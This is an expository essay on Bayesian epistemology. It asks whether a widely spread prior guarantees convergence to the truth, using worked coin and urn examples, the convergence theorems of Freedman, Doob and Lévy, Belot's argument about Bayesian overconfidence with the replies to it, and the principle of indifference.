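# Does a very wide prior guarantee that Bayesian updating reaches the truth?

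## Priors, updating and what it means to reach the truth

Bayesian reasoning treats belief as a matter of degree. A person's credence in a hypothesis is how strongly they believe it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their prior is the set of credences they hold before they take some body of evidence into account, and their posterior is the set they hold afterwards. Under conditionalization, the rule for updating from prior to posterior, the new credence in a hypothesis equals the old credence in it given the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes this as setting the credence of every possibility that conflicts with the evidence to zero, then scaling up the rest by a common factor until they sum to one. If one of the remaining possibilities started out twice as credible as another, it therefore stays twice as credible.

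Bayesian updating doesn't specify which prior to start from, so two people who follow it perfectly can draw different conclusions from the same data. A popular answer is that the choice of prior hardly matters as long as the prior is wide enough. In *Bayesian Orgulity*, Belot (2013) calls it folklore among philosophical Bayesians that people who spread their credence, in some intuitive sense of "spread", across all the available hypotheses are bound to reach the truth.

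Belot thinks the folklore contains only a fairly small kernel of truth. It is right, or nearly so, for someone learning a coin's bias from its tosses, but wrong for typical priors when a chance process has infinitely many possible outcomes. You also can't learn whether a coin is a nickel or a dime by tossing it, however many times you do so. Judging the claim for any other problem requires definitions, because "spread" and "the truth" can each mean several things.

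### Bayes' rule in odds form

The odds of one hypothesis against another are the ratio of their probabilities. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives for comparing two hypotheses, conditionalization becomes a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under the first hypothesis than under the second.

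Suppose a coin is either fair or weighted to land heads two times in three. Ana has a credence of 0.2 that it is weighted, so her prior odds for "weighted" are 1 to 4. A head has probability 2/3 under "weighted" and 1/2 under "fair", so each head multiplies the odds by 4/3, and each tail multiplies them by 2/3. Ten tosses with eight heads give a likelihood ratio of (4/3)⁸ × (2/3)², which is about 4.4. Ana's posterior odds are therefore about 1.1 to 1, a credence of 0.53.

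Tom starts at even odds, sees the same tosses, and ends at 4.4 to 1, a credence of 0.82. His odds were four times Ana's before the tosses and will remain four times hers however many tosses they see, because the same evidence multiplies both. But the factor of four makes less difference to their credences as the likelihood ratio grows. Once the ratio reaches 10,000, Ana's credence is 0.9996 and Tom's is 0.9999. Bayesians usually mean this when they say that priors "wash out", and it depends on evidence accumulating.

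Bayesian updating can't raise a probability that starts at zero, since zero times anything is zero. Belot, in *Objectivity and Bias*, gives the example of someone who begins certain that a coin is fair. Even if the coin lands heads every time, that person can remain certain it is fair, however many tosses they watch. Wide priors are appealing largely because people want to avoid this.

### What people mean by a wide prior

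Statisticians speak of wide, diffuse, vague and noninformative priors, but none of these words has a fixed meaning, and they are used for at least five different ideas. *Weak Informativity and the Information in One Prior Relative to Another* (2012) states that no precise definition of a noninformative prior exists. *The effect of prior probabilities on quantification and propagation of imprecise probabilities* (2017) notes that a diffuse prior need not be uniform and can carry more information than a uniform one.

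The most familiar wide prior is a flat density, which gives equal probability to intervals of equal length. This is straightforward for a coin's bias, which lies between 0 and 1. But a flat density over the whole number line has an infinite total, and it puts infinitely more weight outside any finite interval than inside it. Stan's *weakly informative shapes*, a 2017 case study for users of the statistical program Stan, uses this to argue that flat priors are far from neutral. When data are few, they pull estimates towards extreme values, as does a very broad prior, such as a uniform one from −1000 to 1000.

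Heavy tails are a separate property, meaning that probability falls slowly away from the centre of the prior. At ten units from the centre, the density of a standard normal distribution (the bell curve) is about 2 × 10⁻²² of its peak, while that of a standard Cauchy distribution, also a single symmetric hump, is still about a hundredth of its peak. The Stan case study simulates a case where this difference decides the outcome. A small company's true income on a dry day is $10,000, the prior is centred at zero with a scale of $1,000, and there are ten days of data. The posterior stays a few thousand dollars above zero with a normal prior, but settles around the true value with a Cauchy prior of the same scale.

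A prior has full support if, roughly, it gives every region of the space of hypotheses some probability. Most of the theorems use this condition, so it is discussed separately below.

A fourth idea is to give some probability to every hypothesis that anyone could write down. Anything a person writes in a fixed alphabet is a finite string of symbols, and all the finite strings fit into one endless list. We can give the first item on the list a probability of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, so that every item has a positive probability and the total is one. Finally, some people use a set of priors instead of a single one, which matters most when evidence stays sparse.

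A prior can be wide in one of these senses and narrow in another, so calling a prior "wide" is not very informative unless you say which sense you mean. The standard normal prior has full support on the number line but very light tails. The uniform prior from −1000 to 1000 is completely flat over that range but excludes 1001. A prior that gives positive probability to every fraction between 0 and 1, and to nothing else, has full support over the possible biases of a coin, because every interval contains a fraction, but it gives probability zero to the bias being irrational.

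### Full support and hypotheses with probability zero

A neighbourhood of a hypothesis is everything within some distance of it, however small that distance is. A hypothesis is in the support of a prior if the prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of that hypothesis. The prior has full support if this holds for every hypothesis in the space. Linero (2026) explains in *A Simple Example of Bayesian Nonparametric Inconsistency* that, with full support, some hypotheses drawn at random from the prior could land as close as you like to the truth, whatever the truth is.

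The definition of support requires positive prior probability only for the regions around a hypothesis, not for the hypothesis itself. Lin (2025), in *The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?*, discusses the flat prior on a coin's bias, under which the probability of any interval is its length. A single point has length zero, so every exact value of the bias has prior probability zero but is still in the support.

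A flat prior gives zero probability to any exact bias, but updating can still concentrate credence around the true one. Suppose the true bias is 0.6. The flat prior gives 2% to the interval from 0.59 to 0.61. That rises to about 16% after 100 tosses with 60 heads, and to about 96% after 10,000 tosses with 6,000 heads. With more tosses, the same would happen for any narrower interval around 0.6. The person who was certain that the coin was fair had no credence near 0.6 for the tosses to increase.

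A prior cannot always give every hypothesis a positive probability. At most ten mutually exclusive hypotheses can have a probability of 1/10 or more, at most a hundred can have 1/100 or more, and so on, so the hypotheses with positive probability can always be put in a list. The possible biases of a coin are too numerous for any list, even an infinite one, so any prior over them must give some of them probability zero. Lin notes that requiring a positive probability for every hypothesis, which philosophers call Regularity, would rule out one of the most common priors in statistics.

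Some philosophers respond by allowing infinitesimal credences, which are greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. Lin has an example against this too, in which someone wonders whether all ravens are black. They give a credence of about 1/2 to the first nonblack raven being the first one they see, 1/4 to its being the second, 1/8 to its being the third, and so on, and an infinitesimal credence to all ravens being black. After they see *n* black ravens, the remaining alternatives still have a total prior credence of 1/2ⁿ. Updating divides the infinitesimal by roughly that number, and the result is still infinitesimal. So even if all ravens are black, the person's credence that they are would never get near 1/2. Whether a hypothesis has a starting credence above zero is therefore a poor guide to whether anyone can learn it.

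### What counts as reaching the truth

In the folklore claim, reaching the truth most naturally means that the posterior concentrates on the true hypothesis. This allows for approximation. In *Objectivity and Bias*, Belot considers someone with a flat prior on a coin's bias. After *m* heads in *n* tosses, their best guess at the bias is (*m* + 1)/(*n* + 2). This is always a rational number, so it never exactly equals an irrational bias, but with enough tosses it gets as close as anyone could want.

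A definition of reaching the truth must also allow for bad luck. A fair coin can land heads a third of the time forever, and anyone with a reasonable prior who watched it would become more and more sure of the wrong answer. Such sequences are possible but have probability zero if the coin is fair. Statisticians therefore call a prior consistent at a hypothesis if, were that hypothesis true, the posterior would concentrate around it with probability one as data grow. A prior that is consistent at every hypothesis in the space is simply called consistent. Belot remarks that someone certain that a coin has a one-third chance of heads has a prior that is consistent only at that hypothesis.

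Accurate prediction is a weaker goal than reaching the truth. In Belot's example, a coin lands heads with probability either two-thirds or one-third, and is also a nickel, a dime or a quarter. Someone who watches enough tosses will give the right probability to the next one but learn nothing about the denomination. That may be all a forecaster needs, but someone who wanted to know what the coin was will not have found out.

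The last meaning of "reaching the truth" is reaching agreement. *Change My View?* (2026) describes the "optimistic thesis" that rational people who acquire the same evidence will resolve their disagreements. The theorem behind it, due to Blackwell and Dubins in 1962, concerns agreement about future observations. It requires the two people's initial opinions to be compatible, which means roughly that neither rules out something the other considers possible. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) treats this condition as essentially unavoidable.

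People can agree and be wrong, or predict accurately while still disagreeing about something else. Two people who are both certain that a weighted coin is fair will agree at every step, though both are wrong. Two others who start with different views on whether the coin is a nickel or a dime may come to make identical, accurate predictions about its tosses and never agree on the denomination. Convergence of expert opinion is therefore some evidence that the experts have learned something, but only if they did not share a blind spot to begin with.

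### How far apart two hypotheses are

How fast evidence separates two hypotheses depends on how differently they distribute probability over what one might see. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average log likelihood ratio per observation in favour of the true distribution over a rival. For Ana and Tom's coin, if it really is weighted, two tosses in three contribute ln(4/3) on average and one in three contributes ln(2/3):

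(2/3) × ln(4/3) + (1/3) × ln(2/3) ≈ 0.057

A typical toss multiplies the odds in favour of the truth by only about 1.06. The divergence is zero when two hypotheses give the same probabilities to everything observable, and it is infinite when the rival gives probability zero to an outcome that is possible under the true hypothesis.

That second possibility motivates a stricter kind of support. A prior has Kullback-Leibler support at the truth if, for any positive threshold, however small, it gives positive probability to the set of hypotheses whose divergence from the truth is below that threshold. A hypothesis can be close to the truth by another measure of distance but have infinite Kullback-Leibler divergence from it, so a prior with full support in the ordinary sense may still lack Kullback-Leibler support. Linero calls it naive to hope that "large support" alone secures consistency.

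A problem is identifiable if different hypotheses give different probabilities to the observable data. The problem of the nickel and the dime is not identifiable, because the likelihood ratio between them is exactly 1 for every toss, so the prior odds never change. A prior is misspecified if it doesn't cover the true hypothesis. Even a prior with full support can be misspecified, because full support is relative to a chosen space of hypotheses. A flat prior over a coin's bias has full support over constant biases but gives zero probability to a bias that drifts as the coin wears. Similarly, a prior over one standard family of curves covers only a small part of the space of all possible distributions, as *Bayesian analysis for a generalised Dirichlet process prior* (2026) points out, and whole neighbourhoods outside that part have probability zero.

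### The questions to ask, in order

Anyone who relies on a wide prior, or on a conclusion someone else drew from one, has several questions to answer in order, because a bad answer to an early question can make the later ones pointless.

1. What would count as success: finding the true hypothesis, predicting well, or bringing people to agree?
2. What space does the prior cover, in which sense is it wide there, and could the truth lie outside?
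3. Is that kind of width enough for consistency? Belot reports a rule of thumb among statisticians that full support should do when there are finitely many unknowns and the problem is identifiable, but not when there are infinitely many.
4. Can the available evidence tell the hypotheses apart at all? If it can't, there is no point in working out how much of it to collect.
5. How large a likelihood ratio would it take to overcome the prior odds, and will that much evidence arrive before the decision is due?
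6. If the posterior looks wrong, does the fault lie with the prior or with the way someone updated it?
7. If the evidence will stay sparse, meaning that its total likelihood ratio in the time available is too small to overcome the differences between reasonable priors, how much of the conclusion comes from the choice of prior?

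## What the convergence theorems guarantee, and to whom

The common belief that a wide prior leads to the truth rests on a few theorems. The most reassuring one applies to coins, dice and other processes with a fixed, finite list of outcomes, and an outsider can check whether a given prior meets its condition. The more general theorems are weaker than they seem, because they show only that failure has probability zero under the learner's own prior.

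### Finitely many possible outcomes

Suppose someone rolls a die repeatedly, the rolls are independent, and the chance of each face never changes. A hypothesis about the die is a list of six chances that add up to one. For any process of this kind with finitely many outcomes, Freedman proved in 1963 that a prior is consistent at a hypothesis if and only if the hypothesis is in the prior's support. So a prior with full support is consistent whatever the true chances are, which is why Belot accepts the folklore for coins.

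This works because the evidence compounds with every observation, while the handicap from a bad prior stays fixed. For example, a learner might be almost sure that a coin is fair when its true bias is 0.6. They spread one millionth of their credence evenly over biases between 0.59 and 0.61 and put the rest on exactly 0.5. The Kullback-Leibler divergence of "fair" from the truth is about 0.020 per toss, while for biases in the interval it is at most about 0.0002. A typical toss therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the interval by about 1.02. The odds start at a million to one against, become even after about 700 tosses, and reach a million to one in favour after about 700 more.

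Having finitely many outcomes matters because any hypothesis close enough to the truth then also has a small divergence from it. One of the faces that can come up on a die has the smallest chance, so a hypothesis close enough to the truth gives every such face nearly the right chance. With infinitely many outcomes there is no smallest chance, and Freedman showed that full support is not enough in that case.

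### Doob's theorem and Lévy's theorem

Doob's theorem (1949) applies much more widely, including to processes with infinitely many outcomes. Doob published only an outline of the proof, and Miller's *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (2018) gives it in full. The theorem assumes that the observations are independent draws from one distribution, that the hypotheses are identifiable, and that some technical conditions hold. If the true hypothesis is drawn at random from the learner's prior and the data are then generated from it, the posterior concentrates around that hypothesis with probability one. Equivalently, the prior assigns a total probability of one to the hypotheses at which it is consistent.

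Lévy's upward theorem, from 1937, is about the data sequence itself. Zaffora Blando (2024), in *Pride and Probability*, treats it as the standard example of a Bayesian convergence theorem. Suppose a learner watches an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, one bit at a time, and asks a question about the whole sequence, such as whether it contains infinitely many 1s. By the theorem, the learner's credence in "yes" tends to 1 if the answer is yes and to 0 if it is no, except on a set of sequences with prior probability zero. The theorem also covers estimates of numerical quantities whose average size under the prior is finite.

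The proofs of both theorems use martingales. A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value, like a gambler's fortune in a fair game. A Bayesian's credence behaves this way under their own prior. Ana, from the earlier example, has a credence of 0.2 that her coin is weighted towards heads. By her own reckoning the next toss has a 53.3% chance of landing heads, which would raise her credence to 0.25, and a 46.7% chance of landing tails, which would lower it to 0.143:

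0.533 × 0.25 + 0.467 × 0.143 ≈ 0.2

She expects to learn something from the toss, but she can't expect to move in any particular direction.

A martingale that stays within a fixed range, as a credence stays between 0 and 1, must converge. Suppose Ana's credence kept falling below 0.4 and climbing back above 0.6. A bettor could buy a bet on "weighted" each time its price fell below 0.4 and sell it each time the price passed 0.6. Each climb would earn at least 0.2, and the bettor would never have more than 0.4 at risk. No such scheme has a positive expected profit in a fair game, so Ana must expect at most two of these climbs on average, and an endless series of them has probability zero. The same reasoning rules out endless climbs between any other pair of levels, so her credence must approach some limit.

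The remaining task is to show that the limit is the truth. For Lévy's theorem this is easy, because the complete sequence determines whether any hypothesis about it is true. For Doob's theorem, long-run frequencies converge to the true distribution by the law of large numbers, and identifiability ensures that only one hypothesis fits that distribution. Miller spends most of the proof making that last step rigorous.

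### Probability one under whose prior?

Doob's theorem applies even to the learner who is certain that a coin has a one-third chance of landing heads. Their prior is consistent only at one-third, but it assigns that value a probability of one, so the theorem holds trivially.

Miller replies that this is a complaint about a badly chosen prior. If there are finitely many unknowns and the prior has a positive density everywhere, then any set with prior probability zero also has zero volume. The prior is therefore consistent everywhere except, at worst, on a set of zero volume. Nobile used this argument in 1994 to prove consistency for models that mix an unknown number of components. This is a good defence for ordinary statistical models. However, Miller concedes that the theorem can't establish whether any particular hypothesis is one of the exceptions, and that with infinitely many unknowns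 the exceptions can make up a very large set, even for a prior that looks sensible.

The philosophers Clark Glymour and John Earman raised a more general objection, which Nielsen (2019), in *Essays on Learning and Induction*, accepts as correct. The theorems show that Bayesians are certain they will converge to the truth, not that they will. Brian Skyrms, whom Zaffora Blando quotes, considered a learner who asks why the truth shouldn't lie in the set of probability zero. He replied that this probability is the learner's own degree of belief, so the learner already answered the question by giving the set probability zero.

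Skyrms's answer addresses a learner's self-doubt, since nobody can hold coherent credences of this kind and also be a complete sceptic about learning from experience. It does much less for anyone else deciding whether to trust the learner. A reader of someone else's Bayesian analysis can't rely on the analyst's certainty that the failure set is negligible, and needs an independent reason to think that the truth lies outside it. Doob's theorem alone doesn't provide that reason, though Freedman's result does in the case of the die.

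Nielsen works out when a Bayesian's credences are sure to settle in every case, not just with probability one. This happens only if the prior probabilities of the propositions they learn never become arbitrarily small. Coin tossing violates this condition, because someone who thinks the coin is fair gives any particular sequence of 20 tosses a probability of less than one in a million, and each further toss halves it.

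### When two learners come to agree

Blackwell and Dubins's theorem on agreement applies to two people whose priors assign probability zero to the same events. If both see the same evidence, each is certain that their opinions will merge, meaning that the largest gap between their credences about future events will shrink towards zero.

The condition is more demanding than it sounds. Suppose Bea is certain that a coin is fair, and Carl has a flat prior over its bias. Bea gives probability 1 to the event that the frequency of heads tends to exactly one half, while Carl gives it probability 0. If the coin is fair, then after a million tosses they will almost agree about the next toss, but their credences in that event will still be 1 and 0.

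Suppose Carl had instead given a thousandth of his credence to the coin being exactly fair. Bea could then be sure that his opinions would come to match hers. Carl couldn't be sure that their opinions would come to match, because he would still think the coin was probably biased, and Bea would never notice if it was.

Nielsen and Rush Stewart argue, in joint work that forms part of Nielsen's dissertation, that rationality does not require people's priors to agree on what has probability zero, and that there is no reason to expect real people's priors to do so. Relaxing this condition even slightly can allow two people's opinions to polarize on an infinite stream of shared evidence. Where opinions do merge, the guarantee again holds only with probability one under each person's own prior. Huttegger (2022) observes in *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth* that any charge of overconfidence against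 the other theorems therefore applies to this one too.

### Belot's argument

Belot argues that the convergence theorems count against Bayesianism, because they imply that a Bayesian must be certain of success at tasks where failure is typical.

In one version of the task, a learner sees a sequence of 0s and 1s one bit at a time and must judge whether it is eventually periodic, meaning that from some point on it repeats the same block forever. A finite opening and a finite block specify any such sequence, so all of them can be put in one infinite list. However many bits the learner has seen, the sequence could still turn out either way. Belot's standard of success is lenient. After some point, the learner's credence that the sequence is eventually periodic must stay at or above one half if it is, and below one half if it isn't.

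A prior with full support can still permanently rule out the true answer. For example, a prior that treats the bits as tosses of a fair coin has full support, but it gives the eventually periodic sequences a total probability of zero, and no data can change that. Another prior puts all its probability on a list of the eventually periodic sequences, with 9/10 on the first, 9/100 on the second and so on. It also has full support, since every finite run of bits begins some sequence on the list, but anyone who holds it will always be certain that the sequence is eventually periodic.

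Belot therefore considers priors that he calls open-minded. A prior is open-minded about a question if, after any finite run of data, some continuations would bring the credence in "yes" to one half or more and others would bring it below one half. An even mixture of the two priors just described is open-minded.

A learner with the mixed prior is easy to mislead. Suppose the sequence of all zeros comes first on the list, and the learner sees ten zeros. Each zero halves the fair-coin part of the prior but leaves the weight on the all-zeros sequence unchanged, so the learner's credence that the sequence being observed is eventually periodic rises above 99.8%. Now suppose each further bit contradicts the most probable listed sequence still possible. Each such bit removes at least nine-tenths of the listed part but only half of the fair-coin part, so the odds on "eventually periodic" fall at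 least fivefold. After five of these bits, the credence is below 25%.

The next step is to pick any eventually periodic sequence that fits the fifteen bits so far and keep showing bits from it. That sequence had some positive prior probability, however small, and the fair-coin part keeps halving, so the credence eventually rises above one half again. Contradicting that sequence lowers the credence again, and repeating the two steps forever produces a sequence on which the learner never stops changing their mind. Belot proves that every open-minded prior has sequences like this. He also proves that every prior, open-minded or not, fails on infinitely many sequences, and that no finite run of data can rule all of them out.

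Belot argues that such failures are typical in a topological sense. A set of sequences is nowhere dense if every finite run of bits can be extended to a longer finite run that no sequence in the set begins with. A set is meagre if it is a union of countably many nowhere dense sets, and a property is typical if the sequences that lack it form a meagre set.

Typicality can be described with a game in which two players build a sequence together, taking turns to add as many bits as they like. A property is typical exactly when the second player can guarantee that the finished sequence has it, whatever the first player does. If the learner has an open-minded prior, the second player can use every turn to push the learner's credence above one half and then back below. So a typical sequence makes the learner keep changing their mind forever. But Lévy's theorem implies that the learner assigns probability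 zero to the set of all sequences on which they fail to converge to the truth.

Belot objects to Bayesians' certainty that they will succeed, not to their failure at the task, since any method that always remains open to changing its answer fails too. Someone might reasonably adopt a prior as the best one available for a hard problem and still think it could fail, but a Bayesian isn't allowed to think both.

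Belot also anticipates two replies. First, a Bayesian might dismiss the sequences that cause failure as sceptical scenarios, like the possibility that all experience is a dream. The comparison doesn't hold, because in this task the data eventually rule out every false sequence. Second, a Bayesian might call open-minded priors irrational. Against this, Belot asks us to imagine a physical system that is probably chaotic but might have a very long and complicated cycle. It would be odd if rationality required an observer to believe that some finite record could settle for good whether the system has such a cycle.

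Banning open-minded priors wouldn't remove the problem, because a related one affects every prior. Suppose a forecaster announces the probability of snow each day. We can separate the days when the forecast was at least 50% from the days when it was lower, and ask whether the average error in each group tends to zero. Every Bayesian forecaster is certain that it will, but for each of them this fails on typical sequences of weather.

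### Is topological size the right standard?

The weakest part of the argument is the step from "typical" to "deserves some credence". If a coin is fair, the frequency of heads tends to one half with probability one, by the law of large numbers. Yet the sequences with that property form a meagre set, because the second player in the game can keep the frequency from settling by adding ever longer blocks of heads and tails. So anyone who based their credences on topological size couldn't believe that a coin was fair.

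Cisewski and colleagues (2018) took Belot to require that nobody give probability one to a meagre set, and they showed that such requirements have unacceptable consequences. Nielsen and Stewart (2019), in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, argue that this reply attacks a stronger claim than Belot needs. He needs to claim only that people are sometimes permitted to doubt their own success when failure is typical, not that they are required to.

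They seem to be right, which makes the argument harder to dismiss. The fair-coin example shows that modesty can't be compulsory, but not that it should be forbidden. The weaker version still needs a reason to connect typicality with reasonable doubt. Nielsen and Stewart say a convincing version would have to explain when and why confidence should follow typicality, and they have some sympathy with those who think topology is irrelevant here. But the worry can also be stated without topology, because a learner can know exactly how to construct the sequences on which their updating would fail and still have to treat the chance of meeting one as zero.

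### Dropping countable additivity

The convergence theorems assume that probability is countably additive, meaning that the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events occurs equals the sum of their individual probabilities. Some Bayesians accept this rule only for finite lists. The statistician Bruno de Finetti gave the example of a fair lottery with one ticket for every whole number, where each ticket has the same probability of winning. If that probability is positive, the probabilities add up to infinity. If it is zero, countable additivity implies that the probability that some ticket wins is also zero. With only finite additivity, every ticket can have probability zero while the probability that some ticket wins is one.

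Elga (2016), in *Bayesian Humility*, points out that Belot's argument has no force against Bayesians who drop countable additivity. He constructs a finitely additive prior under which the learner expects not to converge to the truth about a particular hypothesis. Dropping countable additivity allows this kind of modesty, which is all Belot asked for, but doesn't ensure it, since versions of the convergence theorem still hold for many finitely additive priors.

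Nielsen and Stewart go further by showing how to build, for any ordinary prior, a finitely additive one that agrees with it about everything a finite number of observations could settle, but is modest because it gives probability one to every typical set. Yet before any data arrive, someone who switched from the ordinary prior to the modest one would make the same bets on every finite run of observations, and would differ only over claims about the infinite future.

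Gong, Kadane and colleagues (2020), in *Deceptive Credences*, object that these priors aren't modest in any useful sense. They distinguish several ways a learner can fail to reach the truth, and consider endless wavering, as in Belot's construction, only moderately bad. In the worst case, which they call deception, the learner becomes certain of something false and can't tell from their own state of mind that it isn't true.

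Gong and colleagues show that the modest priors in Nielsen and Stewart's first construction lead to deception about some hypotheses. If every data sequence leads either to the truth or to deception, the learner becomes certain whatever the data, and their initial admission that they might fail makes no difference to what they later decide. Gong and colleagues also argue that the priors that match an ordinary prior on finite data make it impossible to learn about unobserved parameters, such as a coin's bias, in all the familiar statistical models.

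So this reply succeeds logically, because it shows that Bayesianism without countable additivity permits the doubt that Belot wants to permit. But it seems like a bad choice for someone who wants a prior to learn from, because they would give up learnable parameters just to be allowed to doubt how well they would do on infinitely long sequences.

### Changing the hypotheses or the credences

In 2015, Huttegger instead proposed ignoring any difference between hypotheses that would take infinitely many observations to detect. He used a measure algebra, a mathematical structure in which events that differ only by a set of probability zero count as the same event. If the learner's own prior supplies the probabilities, the failure set counts as the impossible event, which leaves no possibility of failure for the learner to be modest about. This fits the view that a hypothesis is only as meaningful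 as its observable consequences. But it relies on the prior whose confidence was in dispute, and Huttegger later described it as explaining the concern away.

His 2022 paper adds distinctions instead. He models a long series of tosses as having a definite length larger than any ordinary whole number. A learner can observe only an ordinary, finite number of them. Someone who thinks the coin is fair will have a credence of one half that the very last toss lands heads, however many tosses they observe, and can say in advance that they won't get near the truth. By contrast, finite evidence can plausibly bear on the hypothesis that the frequency of heads over the whole series is close to one half.

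In this framework, learners expect to converge to the truth about a hypothesis exactly when they think finite evidence is enough to approximate it. This describes what people should expect from their own inquiries more naturally than blanket confidence or blanket doubt does, and the classical theorems still hold. But whether finite evidence is enough still depends on the learner's own prior, so the framework gives outsiders no new guarantee. Huttegger also says explicitly that he isn't answering Belot's topological argument.

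Weatherson (2015), in *For Bayesians, Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision*, accepts that Belot's argument works against people with precise credences and takes it as a reason to use sets of credences instead. Each precise prior in such a set still gives probability one to its own convergence, but it needn't imply that the others will converge. For example, a set could contain the two closed-minded priors from Belot's task. One always gives "eventually periodic" probability one and the other always gives it probability zero, so the set never reaches a verdict, and both priors imply that it won't. Using sets therefore permits modesty without giving up countable additivity. The risk is that the set never narrows, whatever the evidence, which Vallinder calls belief inertia in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*.

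### Which questions are affected

Zaffora Blando keeps the Bayesian framework and asks how common Belot's problem is. The answer depends mostly on how finite data bear on the question the learner is trying to answer. The table lists her results for learners whose priors have full support, with Belot's task in the last row.

| How data bear on the question | Example | Where the learner succeeds |
|---|---|---|
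| Finite data always settle it | Is there a 1 in the first ten bits? | On every sequence |
| Finite data can prove a "yes" but not a "no" | Does a 1 ever appear in a prime-numbered position? | On typical sequences |
| Finite data can prove a "no" but not a "yes" | Is every bit a 0? | On typical sequences |
| No finite data can prove either answer | Is the sequence eventually periodic? | Depends on the prior; on a meagre set if it is open-minded |

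Full support matters even in the easiest cases. Someone who starts out certain that the first bit is a 1 cannot recover, under the usual rules, if it turns out to be a 0.

The result in the last row depends on the prior as much as on the question. The fair-coin prior gives "eventually periodic" a probability of zero forever, so it leads to the wrong answer only on the eventually periodic sequences, which form a meagre set. A learner can therefore succeed on typical sequences by being closed-minded, provided the hypothesis they rule out is false on those sequences. Zaffora Blando points out that no prior can be open-minded about every hypothesis, so anyone who is open-minded about this one must be closed-minded about another.

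The problem returns for a very wide range of priors when the questions are more complex. For any full-support prior that a computer could calculate, Zaffora Blando constructs questions on which the learner succeeds only on a meagre set of sequences. One question is whether the sequence passes every test in a standard battery of computable tests for whether it was drawn at random from the prior. The learner is certain from the start that it does, although the typical sequence fails at least one of the tests.

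The results are better for quantities that a computer can approximate from the data to any desired accuracy, such as a measurement whose digits arrive one at a time. With a full-support prior, the learner's estimates of these quantities converge to the truth on typical sequences, even if the approximation works only on a set of sequences with prior probability one.

It doesn't cover the long-run frequency of heads for someone with a flat prior on a coin's bias, because any finite run of tosses is compatible with any long-run frequency. On topologically typical sequences the frequency never settles, although this learner is certain that it will. By the topological standard, then, failure is typical even when learning a coin's bias from its tosses. Since that is the clearest success Bayesian learning has, it seems more reasonable to doubt the standard than the learner.

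## Choosing what to spread belief over

Freedman's theorem covers every prior with full support on a coin's bias, so it doesn't help in choosing between them. With limited data, that choice can determine the conclusion. One common suggestion, the principle of indifference, is to give possibilities equal probability when you have no reason to favour any of them. But most problems have several natural lists of possibilities, and equal probabilities over one list often imply very unequal probabilities over another.

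Carnap (1955), in *Statistical and Inductive Probability*, gives the example of an urn that holds blue, red and yellow balls in unknown numbers. Someone with no reason to favour "blue" over "not blue" gives each a probability of 1/2, then splits the second half equally between red and yellow, so red gets 1/4. Someone who starts with "red" or "not red" gives red 1/2 and blue 1/4. A decade earlier, in *On Inductive Logic*, Carnap had concluded that the principle of indifference, which assigns these equal probabilities, leads to contradictions and that we must give it up in its general form.

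In *No Place to Stand*, Norton argues that the problem has no general solution. Suppose a list of places where a person might be includes "in Boston", and someone replaces that item with Boston's ten districts. Spreading belief evenly over the new list gives Boston more probability than before, and the districts could be divided again. Deciding where to stop requires outside knowledge about which divisions matter. Norton concludes that no calculus for weighing evidence can start from a completely neutral state and still learn anything substantial. Belot calls it a commonplace that inductive learning requires substantive expectations about the world. So even people who use a wide prior can't avoid strong opinions, though they can find out which ones their prior contains.

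### Spreading belief over sequences or over biases

Suppose someone is about to toss a coin 1,001 times and gives every possible sequence of heads and tails the same probability. Any particular run of *n* results then has probability 1/2ⁿ. If the first 1,000 tosses all land heads, the probability of another head is

(1/2¹⁰⁰¹) ÷ (1/2¹⁰⁰⁰) = 1/2

The answer would be 1/2 after any other 1,000 results too, because this prior is identical to certainty that the coin is fair and the tosses are independent. Someone who chooses it in order to favour nothing becomes the earlier learner, who can never doubt that a coin is fair.

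Now suppose they spread their belief evenly over the coin's bias instead. If the bias is *p*, the probability of 1,000 heads in a row is *p*¹⁰⁰⁰. The average of *p*ⁿ over all values of *p* from 0 to 1 is 1/(*n* + 1), so 1,000 heads has probability 1/1001 and 1,001 heads has probability 1/1002. The probability of another head is now

(1/1002) ÷ (1/1001) = 1001/1002

For *m* heads in *n* tosses, the same calculation gives the earlier estimate of (*m* + 1)/(*n* + 2), known as Laplace's rule of succession.

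Each of these priors is even over one set of possibilities and uneven over the other. The even spread over sequences implies a 95% chance that 1,000 tosses will contain between 469 and 531 heads. The even spread over biases makes every number of heads from 0 to 1,000 equally likely, so the single sequence with 1,000 heads gets as much probability as all of the roughly 2.7 × 10²⁹⁹ sequences with exactly 500 heads put together.

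Carnap compared the two approaches for four balls drawn from an urn, each black or white. There are sixteen possible sequences but only five possible numbers of black balls. His first method gives each sequence a probability of 1/16. His second gives each number of black balls 1/5, then divides that share evenly among the sequences with that number. If the first three draws are black, white and black, the first method gives a probability of 1/2 that the fourth is black. Under the second method, the sequence that continues with black has a prior probability of 1/20 and the one that continues with white has 1/30, so the probability of black is 3/5, as it is under Laplace's rule.

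Carnap rejected the first method because it never learns from experience. He held that, other things being equal, a future event is more probable the more often similar events have happened in similar circumstances. Glennan (1994), in *Why There Can't be a Logic of Induction*, reports that Carnap also used Hans Reichenbach's argument that if the world is predictable at all, only a method that learns can improve our predictions in the long run.

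The second method favours sequences in which most of the balls are alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* describes this as a bias towards the uniformity of the world. The bias resembles, in a milder form, that of the simplicity-weighted priors discussed later. In 1952 Carnap placed this method in a continuum of methods that differ in how fast their predictions approach the observed frequency, and he never claimed that it was the only adequate one.

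Glennan objects that Carnap's reason works only because he chose an urn. Four tosses of an ordinary coin have the same formal structure as the four draws, with sixteen possible sequences of two symbols. Yet most people would prefer the first method for the coin, since one head is hardly a reason to expect another. They judge the two cases differently because of background beliefs about how the results arise. They assume that the urn has a fixed but unknown mixture and that the coin is fair.

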